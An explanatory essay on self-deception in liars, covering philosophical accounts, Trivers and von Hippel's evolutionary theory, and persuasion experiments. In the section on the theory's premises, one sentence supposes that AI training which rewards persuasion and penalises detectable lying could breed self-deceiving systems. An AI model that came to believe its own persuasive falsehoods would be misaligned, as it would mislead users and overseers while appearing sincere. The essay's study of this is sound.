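# How deceivers come to believe their own lies

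## What it means to believe one's own lie

People who set out to mislead others sometimes end up believing what they said. A seller comes to trust the product they oversold, or a witness starts to remember the version they made up. Philosophers mostly discuss such cases as self-deception, while psychologists study them through experiments on persuasion, attitudes and memory. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several rival accounts of how the change happens, and a few philosophers doubt that self-deception in the strict sense is possible.

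In her essay *Truth and Politics* (1967), the political theorist Hannah Arendt retells a medieval story about a sentry who came to believe his own lie. His job was to warn the town of approaching enemies, and one night he sounded the alarm as a practical joke to scare the townsfolk. Everybody rushed to the walls, and the sentry was the last to join them.

Arendt thought the story showed how much our grip on reality depends on sharing the world with other people. Holding on to any belief alone, true or false, takes strength of character, so the more people a liar convinces, the likelier the liar is to be convinced too. She thought believing one's own lie was worse than lying in cold blood, because the cold-blooded liar still knows the truth, which has "found its last refuge" in that person. Once the liar believes the lie too, nobody is left who could correct it. She also remarked that a joker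 who has fooled himself looks more trustworthy than one who is privately enjoying the prank, and evolutionary biologists later developed this idea into a theory.

Whether the sentry deceived himself depends on how we define self-deception and the terms related to it. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. The alarm counts as a statement, and so as a lie, because everyone in the town knew what it meant. Deception is broader than lying because it includes causing someone to believe something false by accident. In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1997) recalls telling his son that the son's keys were on the desk, which Mele wrongly believed. To believe something is to take it to be true, and belief comes in degrees. Mele counts a person as believing a claim when their confidence in it is above one half. A private belief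 is what a person takes to be true when they have nothing to gain by misreporting it, which may differ from what they say. Self-deception is holding a false belief because one wants or needs to hold it, despite having evidence against it.

To have deceived himself, the sentry must have privately believed, as he ran, that an enemy was coming. He certainly had evidence against it, since he had seen nobody from the tower and had made up the attack. The belief must also have come partly from a wish or a need, which is less clear from the story. On most nights, a whole town running to the walls is excellent evidence of an attack. If that sight persuaded him, he badly misjudged evidence that he had caused, but not because of a wish. If he could not bear to be the only one who knew, or if shame at the panic made him almost welcome a real enemy, then he deceived himself. Arendt's remark about strength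 of character gives some support to this second reading but doesn't settle it. A liar can therefore come to believe a lie without self-deception in the strict sense, since memories also fade and blur whether or not anybody wants them to.

Other sentries could have misled the same town in other ways. A sentry who mistakes a herd of cattle for cavalry in the fog makes an honest error, and will correct it when the fog lifts. One who longs for reinforcements, sees dust on the road at dusk and concludes that they have arrived is thinking wishfully. His wish shapes his belief, but he has little evidence against it. A sentry who calls "all's well" every hour without looking is indifferent to the truth. He has no view about whether the fields are empty, so he is neither lying nor deceived. And a sentry with a damaged memory, asked the next morning why he rang the bell, might describe torches on a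 ridge that he never saw. He is confabulating, which means inventing an account without knowing it.

Self-deception is hardest to distinguish from wishful thinking. Some philosophers say that only self-deceivers intend to mislead themselves. Mele says the difference lies in how strong the evidence against the belief is, which makes it a matter of degree.

### The two paradoxes

Much of the philosophical trouble comes from taking the word "self-deception" literally. In ordinary deception, the deceiver knows the truth and deliberately misleads a victim who does not. Putting one person in both roles produces two paradoxes.

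The static paradox concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. Suppose the owner of a failing shop deceives herself into thinking the shop is sound. As deceiver she believes it is failing, and as victim she believes it is not, so she seems to believe and disbelieve the same thing at the same time. A person can hold contradictory beliefs, for example by believing one thing on one occasion and its opposite on another, and never putting the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) traces the difficulty to the further assumption that the self-deceiver is conscious of both beliefs at once.

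The dynamic paradox concerns the process of deceiving oneself. A trick works because its victim does not know about it. But if the shopkeeper sets out to fool herself, she knows what she is doing and that the conclusion she wants to reach is false. Without that knowledge, it is hard to see in what sense she is carrying out a plan.

Donald Davidson's answer was to divide the mind. In his view the shopkeeper must actually hold both beliefs, because her recognition that the business is failing moves her to cultivate the opposite belief. She can live with the contradiction because a boundary keeps the two apart. This division is more modest than that of the philosopher David Pears, who made the deceiving part a separate centre of agency. Davidson needed only a boundary between conflicting attitudes.

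Critics have asked what reason there is to believe in the division, other than that it helps dissolve the paradox. The philosopher John Heil argued that irrationality can be explained without it, even in the case of a man who insults a student against his own better judgement. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* sets out Heil's argument and rejects it. The division also resolves the static paradox better than the dynamic one, because new evidence about the shop arrives every week and something has to keep it on the right side of the division without the shopkeeper noticing.

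Forgetting over time can separate the deceiver from the deceived, so this kind of self-deception requires no special theory of the mind. Mele imagines a forgetful prankster, Ike, who is good at forging handwriting and has already planted false entries in his friends' diaries. To fool himself the same way, Ike writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class today, counting on his bad memory. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. The Stanford entry has a darker version, in which an official destroys the records of some illegal dealings and fabricates others. A year later, under investigation, she has forgotten the tampering and sincerely concludes from the files that she is innocent. Neither person holds two contradictory beliefs at once, and the deception succeeds because the deceiver forgets it. Mele accepts that Ike deceives himself on purpose, but thinks that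 hardly anybody we would ordinarily call self-deceived is much like him.

For the ordinary cases Mele rejects the comparison with deceiving someone else. He offers four conditions that are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to, in a way biased by motivation.
3. The biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
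4. The evidence the person has at the time supports the opposite conclusion more strongly.

This list includes neither an intention to deceive oneself nor an earlier belief in the truth. Mele deliberately uses ordinary examples. Sid, who is in love with his classmate Roz, hears her refuse a date and mention her steady boyfriend, and decides that she is playing hard to get. Don reads the referees' reports on his rejected article and concludes that they misunderstood a subtle point; when he rereads the reports some weeks later in a cooler mood, he sees that the referees were right. Wanting something to be true can also draw a person's attention away from unpleasant evidence, or lead them to look only where they are likely to find agreeable evidence. Sid's and Don's wishes biased how they handled the evidence and kept them from forming the true belief, so they had no known truth to hide from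 themselves.

Mele's account faces two serious objections. The first is that wishes bias people only some of the time. Don presumably wanted his article to be ready for submission as much as he later wanted the rejection to be unfair, yet he spent another week revising it. Some philosophers conclude that he must have intended to deceive himself about the rejection but not about the article's readiness. Mele replies that the consequences of error differ. Don may have badly wanted to avoid submitting a paper that was not ready, and cared much less about misjudging a rejection. The second objection comes from the psychologists Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur, who ask in a commentary on Mele's article how anyone can stop attending to threatening information without having recognised, at some level, that it is threatening. That question is harder to dismiss, although a person can notice that a line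 of thought is unpleasant without believing its conclusion. Mele's account has the advantage of needing only biases for which there is independent evidence. It does not rule out that some people have a hidden intention to fool themselves, and Mele says only that there is no good reason to suppose one in the usual cases.

Liars fit none of these accounts neatly. Sid never knew that Roz did not love him, but a liar, by definition, starts out disbelieving the lie. A liar who later comes to believe it need not hold both beliefs at once, because people can change their minds over time. Knowing about the plan to deceive doesn't undermine it either, because the plan was to fool somebody else. Most of the difficulty in both paradoxes therefore disappears for liars, and what remains is mainly to find out by experiment what changes a liar's belief and by how much.

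Doubt may make it easier for deceivers to come to believe their own lies. The psychologist Keith Gibbins, in another commentary on Mele, pointed out that people seldom believe or disbelieve anything completely. He imagined a sixteenth-century Jewish convert to Christianity who finds the new doctrine muddled but has a strong motive to find reasons for it because the Inquisition is on the alert. Such a person can knowingly look for favourable arguments and avoid old friends. They can also try to win others over, and take each success as a sign that the new view must be right. The sentry had the same kind of encouragement when he saw the town run.

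### The voice experiment

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, set four criteria for self-deception: a person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They tried to show in the laboratory that people can hold two such beliefs at once. Participants heard clips of themselves and of other people, all speaking the same words, and indicated for each clip whether the voice was their own. Meanwhile, instruments recorded bodily reactions such as sweating and heart rate, as the two men recalled on Radiolab's *Lying to Ourselves* (2014).

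In the first experiment, with 60 undergraduates, some participants failed to recognize their own voice or mistook someone else's for it. Their bodily reactions still tended to match the correct answer. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these participants had correctly identified the voice at some level without being aware of it. A second experiment, with another 60 undergraduates, tested the motive by having participants first experience success or failure. Those who had experienced failure were more likely to miss their own voice, while those who had experienced success were more likely to mistake other voices for their own. The researchers reasoned that people who have just done badly want to avoid confronting themselves.

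The argument is weakest where it infers a belief from a sweating palm. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reports almost exactly the same results with a target voice that was not the listener's own. Mele describes these as the voices of acquaintances. The skin may therefore respond to any familiar voice, and recognizing a voice as familiar does not contradict believing that it is someone else's. Mele adds that the body may react to a weaker signal than a person needs to form any belief, conscious or not.

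Sackeim and Gur answered that if only a person's own report can count as evidence of belief, nobody could ever test for a belief outside awareness. That is a fair reply to anyone who would rule out bodily measures altogether, but it doesn't address the result with other people's voices, which is an ordinary failed control. The success and failure manipulation is better evidence that motives matter, though Gibbins and Douglas offered other explanations for that as well. None of the participants had told a lie beforehand, so even if the experiment had worked perfectly, it would have shown that people can know something without being aware of it, not that a liar can come to believe the lie.

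### Telling belief from continued lying

A liar who has come to believe the story says the same things as one who is still lying, and both will say yes if asked whether they are sincere. Every experiment on the subject therefore needs another way to tell them apart.

Even in experiments that have nothing to do with lying to an audience, it can be hard to tell whether people believe what they say. In a 1984 study that Mele discusses at length, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could. They then told some of them that a healthy heart goes with greater tolerance of such pain, and others that it goes with less. On a second trial, people tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to. They may have fooled themselves, but someone who knew what they had done and was embarrassed about it would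 also have denied it.

Bodily signs might help show whether liars believe their own lies, and a recent experiment suggests how much. Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026), in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, had 32 people solve logic puzzles over 20 rounds. After each round, a computer told them, at random, that they were certainly or probably among the best or the worst. They then had to answer yes when a supposed expert in lie detection asked whether they believed they were among the best. The spoken answer was always the same, so only the speaker's knowledge varied. Skin responses were larger on average when people had certain bad news to hide than when they had certain good news to report, and fell in between when the news was only probable. A liar who half believes the story might well fall in between too, and so be hard to distinguish from someone who was never sure.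 It is also hard to judge any one speaker from these averages, and the skin analysis for the lying rounds used only 21 of the 32 participants.

Researchers more often rely on three other remedies. One is to pay for accurate answers. After the speaker has tried to persuade the audience, researchers ask for an estimate of the truth and pay more the closer it comes, so keeping up the lie costs money. If the estimate still leans towards what the speaker told the audience, the speaker's private belief has probably changed. However, a small payment may not outweigh the embarrassment of backing down. It also matters when speakers learn of the payment, because those who expect it from the start have a reason to keep careful track of the truth while lying.

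Another way to check whether liars believe their own lies is to test their memory later, when they no longer have a reason to defend the lie. Everybody forgets things, so the test needs a comparison group who went through the same events and told the truth about them. Even then, a false memory after a month shows only what the liar believes by that point. It doesn't show what the liar believed while telling the lie, or whether any wish contributed to the change.

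The remaining remedy is to watch what people do when the belief has consequences, for instance whether a fund manager who promotes an investment puts personal savings into it. The sentry ran to the walls, which suggests that he believed his lie. But a prankster afraid of discovery would have run too, because the whole town could see who stayed behind. So might a man who thought an attack unlikely but did not want to risk his life. Mele makes the same point about husbands who say that their wives are faithful but act as if they were not, since a mere suspicion is enough to explain their behavior. The most informative choices are therefore ones that the liar makes in private, with something to lose if the lie is false and little to lose by doubting it.

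## The evolutionary argument that self-deception helps people deceive others

Arendt remarked that a joker who has fooled himself looks more trustworthy than one who is secretly enjoying the prank. The American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers built a theory of self-deception on a similar observation. He first published it in 1976, in one sentence of his foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins's book about natural selection. Trivers reasoned that if deceit is basic to how animals communicate, selection should favour animals that are good at spotting it. That should also favour a degree of self-deception, hiding some facts and motives from the deceiver's own awareness so that "the subtle signs of self-knowledge" do not give the deceiver away. He added that it was naive to think selection always produces more accurate pictures of the world. In *Representations and Decision Rules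 in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) wrote that Trivers's sentence might have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences.

Psychologists were slow to take up the theory. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, it was not well known among experimenters, and Trivers, a theorist, did not test it until he met the psychologist William von Hippel. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) is the fullest statement of the theory. It appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints major articles with commentaries by other researchers and a response from the authors. Pinker's piece was one of these commentaries. Trivers also wrote a popular book on the subject, *The Folly of Fools*. He died in 2026, as his friend Hunter Trace recalls in *7 Ideas That Should Make You Distrust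 Your Own Mind* (2026).

### The premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Deceiving other people often pays.
2. Listeners catch some lies, and punish the liars they catch.
3. People who know they are lying tend to give themselves away.
4. A speaker who believes the false claim does not give these signs.
5. What the speaker gains by being more convincing exceeds what the speaker loses by being wrong.

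If all five hold, and if people inherit the tendency, selection should favour people who come to believe the false things they want others to believe, over many generations. Any process that rewards persuasion and penalises detectable lying, including some ways of training AI systems, might have the same effect.

In *The Folly of Fools*, a review of Trivers's book, Kurzban (2012) calls the mechanism belief copying because the speaker's false belief produces the same belief in the listener. His example is two animals competing for a resource. Each will back down if it thinks the other is much stronger, so an animal that overrates its own strength may win without a fight.

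Von Hippel and Trivers claim that self-deception is for fooling others in the same sense that eyes are for seeing. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith pointed out in his commentary on their article that a biological purpose does not require an intention. The theory therefore avoids the dynamic paradox, because it does not require people to decide to deceive themselves.

The third premise covers several kinds of signs. Liars may be nervous about what will happen if the listener finds out. Their effort to suppress the nervousness can also show, for instance when tensing the body raises the pitch of the voice. Lying can also take more mental effort than telling the truth, since the liar has to keep the real events in mind while making up a different version and checking that it is consistent. That effort may make the liar pause more or give fewer details.

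Von Hippel and Trivers argue that believing one's own false claim has three benefits. The speaker gives off fewer cues to deception. The speaker also avoids the mental effort of lying, which would be a benefit even if no listener ever noticed the effort. And if others discover the falsehood, the speaker may face milder punishment, because people usually treat an honest mistake more gently than a deliberate lie. Courts often make the same distinction when they consider whether a seller accused of fraud knew that the claim was false.

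The evolutionary argument also extends beyond particular lies. It holds that people who overrate themselves can display more confidence than their abilities justify, and that displaying confidence brings social advantages.

### A worked example

Suppose a dealer wants to sell a lame horse as a sound one. He can say it is sound while knowing it is lame, or he can first come to believe it is sound. In the second case, his statement is not strictly a lie, because he believes it, but "believed lie" is a convenient name for it. The figures below are invented for illustration.

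Let *G* be the dealer's gain if the buyer believes him. Let *d* be the chance that the buyer catches a knowing lie and *P* the penalty for it. Let *e* be the chance that the buyer catches a believed lie and *Q* the penalty for that. Finally, let *C* be the cost to the dealer of acting on a false belief, for example by riding the horse over a mountain pass himself. The two strategies are then worth, on average:

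Knowing lie: (1 − *d*)*G* − *dP*

Believed lie: (1 − *e*)*G* − *eQ* − *C*

Subtracting the first from the second shows that belief pays when

(*d* − *e*)*G* + *dP* − *eQ* > *C*

If *G* = 100, *P* = 100, *Q* = 40, *d* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.2, the knowing lie is worth 70 − 30 = 40. The believed lie is worth 80 − 8 = 72, minus *C*, the loss caused by the false belief. The believed lie is therefore worth more when *C* is below 32.

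Of those 32 points, 10 come from the extra sales the dealer makes by being more convincing, 10 from paying penalties less often, and 12 from the lighter penalty when the buyer catches him. If belief made the dealer no harder to catch (*d* = *e*) and earned him no leniency (*P* = *Q*), the threshold would be zero, and a false belief that did him any harm would not be worth holding.

The formula compares two ways of deceiving and leaves out honesty. If the dealer could get 50 for the horse by admitting that it is lame, he would do better to tell the truth than to lie knowingly, but a believed lie would still beat honesty as long as *C* was under 22. Self-deception could therefore make some deceptions worthwhile that otherwise would not be. The formula also leaves out the mental effort of lying, which would reduce the payoff of the knowing lie and raise the threshold by the same amount.

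The example shows only that the argument is coherent. Whether selection ever favoured self-deception depends on the real values, which nobody has measured for the conditions in which humans evolved.

### How well people catch liars

The best-known objection is that people are bad at detecting lies, so liars' behaviour is unlikely to give them away. A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

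Liars also behave less distinctively than most people think. A 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to deception. Liars were somewhat more tense than truth-tellers and told less compelling stories, but many of the behaviours had little or no connection with lying.

Von Hippel and Trivers answer that these experiments make lying easy. The liar and the judge are usually strangers, little depends on the outcome, and the judge seldom gets to ask questions. Our ancestors mostly lied to people who knew them well and could question them, and the stakes were sometimes high. The 2003 review partly supports this reply, since it found stronger cues to deception when speakers were motivated to succeed and when they were lying about something they had done wrong.

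But high stakes affect honest people too. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who are motivated to be believed tend to look deceptive, and an innocent suspect may sweat as much as a guilty one. In the example, high stakes may raise *e* as well as *d*, and the theory depends on a difference between them.

In laboratory experiments, judges correctly classify 61% of true statements and mistake the other 39% for lies. A self-deceiver who behaved exactly like a truth-teller would therefore arouse suspicion 39% of the time, compared with 47% for a knowing liar. This difference of eight percentage points is close to the ten in the horse example. With that example's gain of 100 and a penalty of 100 for both kinds of lie, it would justify a false belief that loses the deceiver up to 16. An accuracy of 54% is thus compatible with the theory, provided that being wrong does little harm. The calculation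 favors the theory in one respect, because the experiments require a verdict on every statement, whereas people in ordinary life rarely suspect anybody of lying.

A speaker might also escape detection without believing anything false. In a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, the psychologist David Dunning suggested that people may deceive others better by not caring about the truth than by deceiving themselves. A sentry who calls "all's well" without looking has no guilty knowledge to conceal, and he doesn't have to believe that the fields are empty. Indifference would give him many of the benefits that von Hippel and Trivers describe with less danger to himself, since he could still look over the wall when his own safety depended on it. It would be less useful to a horse dealer who has already seen his horse limp, because he does have knowledge to conceal.

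### Claims that listeners can check

People can check a claim however sincere the speaker seems. In 2002, the communication researchers Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked 202 students to describe a recent occasion when they had discovered a lie. The students had mostly relied on what other people told them, physical evidence or a confession, and they often discovered the lie days or weeks later. They had hardly ever caught a liar purely from how the person spoke and behaved at the time.

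This is a more serious problem for the theory than the 54% figure, because the best evidence against a false claim usually lies outside the speaker. The problem matters less for claims that are hard to check, such as those about a suitor's devotion, a person's courage or their reasons for having done something. The theory is most plausible for claims of this kind, many of which people make about themselves.

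In the horse example, the effect of checking depends heavily on how leniently honest mistakes are punished. Suppose half of all buyers have the horse examined and always find that it is lame, while the rest still judge the dealer by his manner. The chance of catching him rises to 0.65 for a knowing lie and 0.60 for a believed one. If both kinds of lie carry a penalty of 100, the threshold for *C* falls from 20 to 10. If an honest mistake carries a lighter penalty of 40, the threshold rises from 32 to 46, because the dealer is now caught more often and sincerity is his main protection.

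So where claims are easy to check, the argument depends heavily on self-deceivers being punished less than liars. That requires the people who decide on the punishment to tell sincere error from a lie, which laboratory judges find difficult. But those who punish may have better evidence after the event. If the dealer had put his own daughter on the lame horse, the buyer would have good reason to think he believed it was sound. His protests of innocence would not be good evidence, because a liar would make them too.

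The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in another commentary that self-deception can make lies do more damage to relationships. A horse dealer who knows he lied can apologise and return the money when the buyer complains, but one who believes his own lie will insist that the buyer must have injured the horse.

### The cost of being wrong

Selection acts on what animals do, and an animal generally does better with accurate information. Pinker accepts that this may not hold when there is an audience, but he thinks many psychologists have stretched the theory of self-deception to cases where there is nobody to deceive, for example by claiming that people are unrealistically optimistic because optimism motivates them.

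An inaccurate belief distorts every decision that draws on it. Pinker illustrates this with a person who checks the thermometer every day and ends up dressing too warmly. Altering the thermometer to read 70 degrees Fahrenheit when the temperature is 65 would lead the person to dress correctly. But on a 30-degree night it would read 35, and the person would leave the potted plants outside and lose them to the frost. It would be better to change the rule for when to put on a sweater, which affects only that decision.

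He makes the same point about risk. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth attempting at those odds, but a person attempts things only when the chance seems better than 50%. Evolution could make the person believe the chance is 70%. It could equally make the person willing to act on any chance above 30%, with no delusion. Anyone who explains optimism as a source of motivation has to show why the false belief would be better than the lower threshold.

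A horse dealer could adopt a rule of lying whenever it pays, but the rule works less well in front of an audience because it doesn't remove the tension in his voice. If only real belief removes that tension, he will deceive others better by believing the lie than by following the rule. Pinker therefore endorses Trivers's original argument but rejects many of its extensions.

Kurzban applies this test to Trivers's own examples. Trivers discusses the 1982 crash of Air Florida Flight 90, in which the pilot underestimated the danger of ice on the wings. Kurzban sees fatal overoptimism there but no clear case of self-deception, since the pilot's belief guided a decision about flying and could not affect the ice. Another example is a man who wrongly believes that a woman is interested in him and so pursues her for longer. If this ever helps him, it does so by making him persistent, and she does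 not have to adopt his belief. He may also miss somebody better suited to him while he persists. He would do better to judge her interest correctly and pursue unlikely matches when they were worth the effort.

Kurzban also complains that the book describes one disaster after another caused by false beliefs but says little about how the harm from such beliefs fits into the theory. He does not think this is necessarily a contradiction, because a readiness to adopt persuasive false beliefs might have helped people in the small groups in which they evolved, even if it can be disastrous in a cockpit. That is a fair defence, but it means modern disasters are not evidence for or against the theory, and we have little direct evidence of how much false beliefs harmed our ancestors.

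A false belief would harm the deceiver less if it lasted only while he was deceiving someone. A horse dealer might believe his horse was sound while the buyer was in the yard, then remember its limp when choosing a mount for himself. For this to happen, he would have to retain the truth somewhere in his mind.

### Whether the truth stays in the mind

Pinker argues that self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one systematically inaccurate, with the part of the mind that has the accurate one controlling what reaches the other part. A mind with only the inaccurate version is mistaken, like a badly adjusted thermostat, rather than self-deceived. The inaccurate version impresses the audience, and the accurate one keeps the person from losing all touch with reality.

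Von Hippel and Trivers think the mind can divide in something like this way. They point to differences between conscious and unconscious memories and attitudes, and between automatic and controlled mental processes. For example, a person might sincerely report one attitude but reveal another in a less deliberate response.

In their response to the commentaries, however, von Hippel and Trivers denied that two representations are always necessary. People can also deceive themselves by avoiding unwelcome information. The dealer who suspects a problem and avoids watching the horse trot has no hidden knowledge that it is lame. The definition Kurzban quotes from Trivers's book, in which the true information is held unconsciously "if held at all", also allows for this. This position is close to Mele's view that self-deceivers need never have believed the truth.

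The choice between these views affects the cost-benefit argument as well as the definition. If the dealer keeps an accurate record that he can consult later, *C* may be small. But if this unconscious knowledge shows in the body, as Gur and Sackeim thought it did in their voice experiment, a buyer might notice some of the signs, and believing the lie would conceal less than the fourth premise assumes. If the dealer has no accurate record, he has no hidden knowledge to reveal, but he has lost the information he needs to look after himself.

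Liars who come to believe their own lies are the hardest case for the evolutionary argument to explain. Belief can protect them only if their knowledge of the truth fades or leaves their awareness before the listener makes up their mind. The argument offers a reason why this might be useful, but explains much less about how it would happen during a sale.

### Overconfidence and status

The broader claim about confidence avoids this difficulty, because people can overrate themselves for years before any particular audience appears. Some evidence suggests that overrating oneself brings social rewards. According to Scientific American, researchers followed almost 1,000 Australian high-school boys for two years and found that those who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular over time. These boys did not go on to have better mental health or athletic performance, which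 one might expect if overconfidence worked by keeping up a person's spirits.

Overconfidence about intelligence did not predict popularity. The researchers suggested that sport may have mattered more than cleverness among teenage boys, which is plausible but an after-the-fact explanation. The study also could not show that overconfidence caused the popularity, since an outgoing boy might both overrate himself and make friends easily.

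Some commentators doubted that people inflate their views of themselves to impress others. The psychologists Matthew Brooks and William Swann argued that people often want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering, and that general self-inflation would disrupt social life more than help it. For example, colleagues who believe a person's exaggerated view of his organising skills may give him work he can't do well.

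Pinker questioned whether such cases involve self-deception. He discussed a 2008 experiment in which Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch asked people to pick out their own photograph from a set that included versions altered to be more or less attractive. People tended to choose a flattering version. Pinker asked whether there was any evidence that their brains also held a more accurate view of their looks, or that anything was suppressing it. If not, the participants were only mistaken about their looks. Under von Hippel and Trivers's broader definition, self-deception would depend on whether a wish had biased the participants' judgement and whether mirrors had given them good evidence against it, and would not require a second, more accurate view.

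### An adaptation or a by-product

Self-deception may not have evolved to help people deceive others, even if it sometimes has that effect. Psychologists had long explained it by its benefits to the self-deceiver, such as protecting self-esteem or keeping up motivation. Pinker's argument about decision rules counts against these as evolutionary explanations, but they may still be right about what people get out of their illusions, since a flattering belief can be comforting whether or not comfort ever helped people have more children.

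The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued in 2007 that self-deception is a spandrel rather than an adaptation. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the term from architecture, where it refers to the tapering spaces that inevitably form between arches supporting a dome. Van Leeuwen thought self-deception was likewise a by-product of other features of the human mind, such as selective attention, that are useful for other reasons. He also pointed out that a deceiver benefits from knowing something the victim does not, so a deceiver who comes to believe the lie loses part of that advantage. Mercier argued similarly in his commentary, attributing the supposed cases of self-deception to people's tendency to think well of themselves, their biased search for supporting evidence and their limited access to their own unconscious minds.

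In their response, von Hippel and Trivers concluded that none of the objections required a major change to their theory. That seems too confident given the objection that self-deception may be a by-product. The five premises describe conditions under which self-deception would be useful, but a trait can be useful without having evolved for that use. Many of the biases they cite would look the same whether they evolved to help people deceive others or arose as by-products.

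The two accounts make different predictions about when people should deceive themselves. If self-deception is a by-product of selective attention and similar habits, having someone to persuade should not particularly affect it. If it evolved to help people fool others, they should become more biased when they have an audience to convince, and more so when that audience is likely to catch a lie. Their private beliefs should shift towards the claim they need to make, and this shift should make them more persuasive.

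## Experiments on whether the need to persuade changes private belief

The evolutionary theory is right only if needing to persuade others changes what people privately believe, and believing a claim makes them more persuasive. Either could be true without the other. A horse dealer might convince himself that a lame horse is healthy and sell no more horses as a result. Or a dealer who is trusting by nature might sell more horses, even if the prospect of a sale never changed what he believed about any of them.

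Von Hippel and Trivers acknowledged in their 2011 article that nobody had examined whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others. The economists van der Weele and Schwardmann recall in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* that they each set out to design an experiment on the question before they began working together. They first described their joint experiment in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017), and the final results followed in 2019.

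### An intelligence test and a reason to boast

In a Munich laboratory, 288 people with an average age of 23 had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from a standard intelligence test. The experimenters put them in anonymous groups of four, and the best two in each group won €2, but nobody learned the result until the end. After the test, half the participants, the "contestants", learned that they would meet four "employers" face to face and could earn €15 if an employer ranked them among the best two in their group. The other half, who would later play the employers, did not yet know about these meetings. Everyone then privately reported the probability that they were in the top two.

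The experimenters paid for these reports in a way that rewarded honesty. Suppose a woman privately thinks she has a 60% chance of being in the top two. After she reports a number, the computer draws another at random. If the computer's number is higher, she gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning €3. If it is lower, she wins the €3 only if she was in the top two. If she claims 80% and the computer draws 70%, she has to rely on her own 60% chance when she could have had a 70% ticket. If she claims 40% and the computer draws 50%, she gets a 50% ticket and gives up a 60% chance. She does best by reporting 60%, because any other number could leave her with the worse of the two chances.

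But the reward for honesty is very small. If the computer is equally likely to draw any number, claiming 80% instead of 60% costs a participant 6 cents on average, and claiming 62% instead of 58% costs about a quarter of a cent. Privacy probably did more than money to keep people honest, since the instructions stressed that no other participant would see the reports.

Contestants put their chances of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, against 57.8% in the control group. Only half of the participants could be in the top two, so the average should have been 50%. Both groups were overconfident, by about 12 and 8 points respectively. The evidence for the 4.2-point difference between them is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 8.4 points, and the difference is not statistically significant if one member of the control group, who reported a 5% chance, is excluded.

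A follow-up experiment with 400 people gave a firmer result. Confidence averaged 60.8% among those who knew about the chance to persuade and 54.4% among those who did not. Across both samples, knowing about it raised confidence by about 6 points, with an interval from 3 to 9. That is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a small effect.

Contestants might have become more confident for other reasons, such as enjoying the thought of the prize, wanting to feel less guilty about boasting, or wanting to look consistent to the experimenter. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for these motives in the follow-up and found no evidence of them. The increase in confidence was larger among people who thought that confidence helps in such interviews, which fits a motive to persuade, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

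### Whether belief makes a speaker more convincing

Confident people may also be better looking or more outgoing, so an employer who prefers them may not be responding to their confidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele addressed this by changing the contestants' confidence at random. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that the computer had drawn from one of two urns. For contestants in the top two, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and for the rest it held 15 red and 5 black. A black ball was good news, but the colour was misleading a quarter of the time. Somebody who had put their chance of being in the top two at 60% should have moved to about 82% after a black ball and about 33% after a red one. The researchers could then compare contestants who had done equally well on the test but had seen different balls.

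In each interview, a contestant sat opposite an employer and spoke one sentence, giving the percentage chance that they were in the top two. The employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture before a bell rang. Employers then estimated each contestant's chances, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning €10.

A black ball raised the employers' estimates by 5.7 percentage points among contestants with the same actual result. Each extra point of private confidence added about 0.32 points to the employer's estimate (interval 0.07 to 0.57), and 0.29 points after controlling for the number the contestant had stated. The contestants said nothing else, so something in their voices or manner must have made the difference. This is the best evidence in these studies that belief itself can help a speaker persuade.

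However, the gain from self-deception was probably modest. Expecting an interview raised confidence by about 6 points. If this added confidence works as well as confidence from a black ball, it would raise an employer's estimate by about 2 points out of 100. That might decide a close contest, but it would seldom be enough for a weak candidate to win. Also, contestants who trusted a misleading black ball were honestly mistaken, not self-deceived, so the interviews test the benefit of holding a belief, whatever its cause.

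In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and touching the face. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory implies that believing one's own claims should help most against listeners like these. Very few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, so the researchers could hardly separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Taken at face value, the results suggest that trained employers ignored confidence and recognised who had done well. Schwardmann and van der Weele think the data are too hard to interpret, which leaves the theory without a proper test on trained listeners.

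Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, looked for a similar pattern among 73 first-year students at two London universities. After their first tutorial, three weeks into university, the students privately predicted the grade and rank that they and each of their classmates would get on the next assignment, earning £1 for each exact prediction. All but two had known nobody in their group before university. The researchers measured self-deception by how far a student's own prediction exceeded the actual result, and deception by how far the classmates' median prediction exceeded that result.

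When students overrated their own performance, their classmates tended to overrate them too. After the researchers controlled for actual performance, the correlation between self-ratings and classmates' ratings was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. About six weeks later the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, so the link had not weakened as the students got to know one another.

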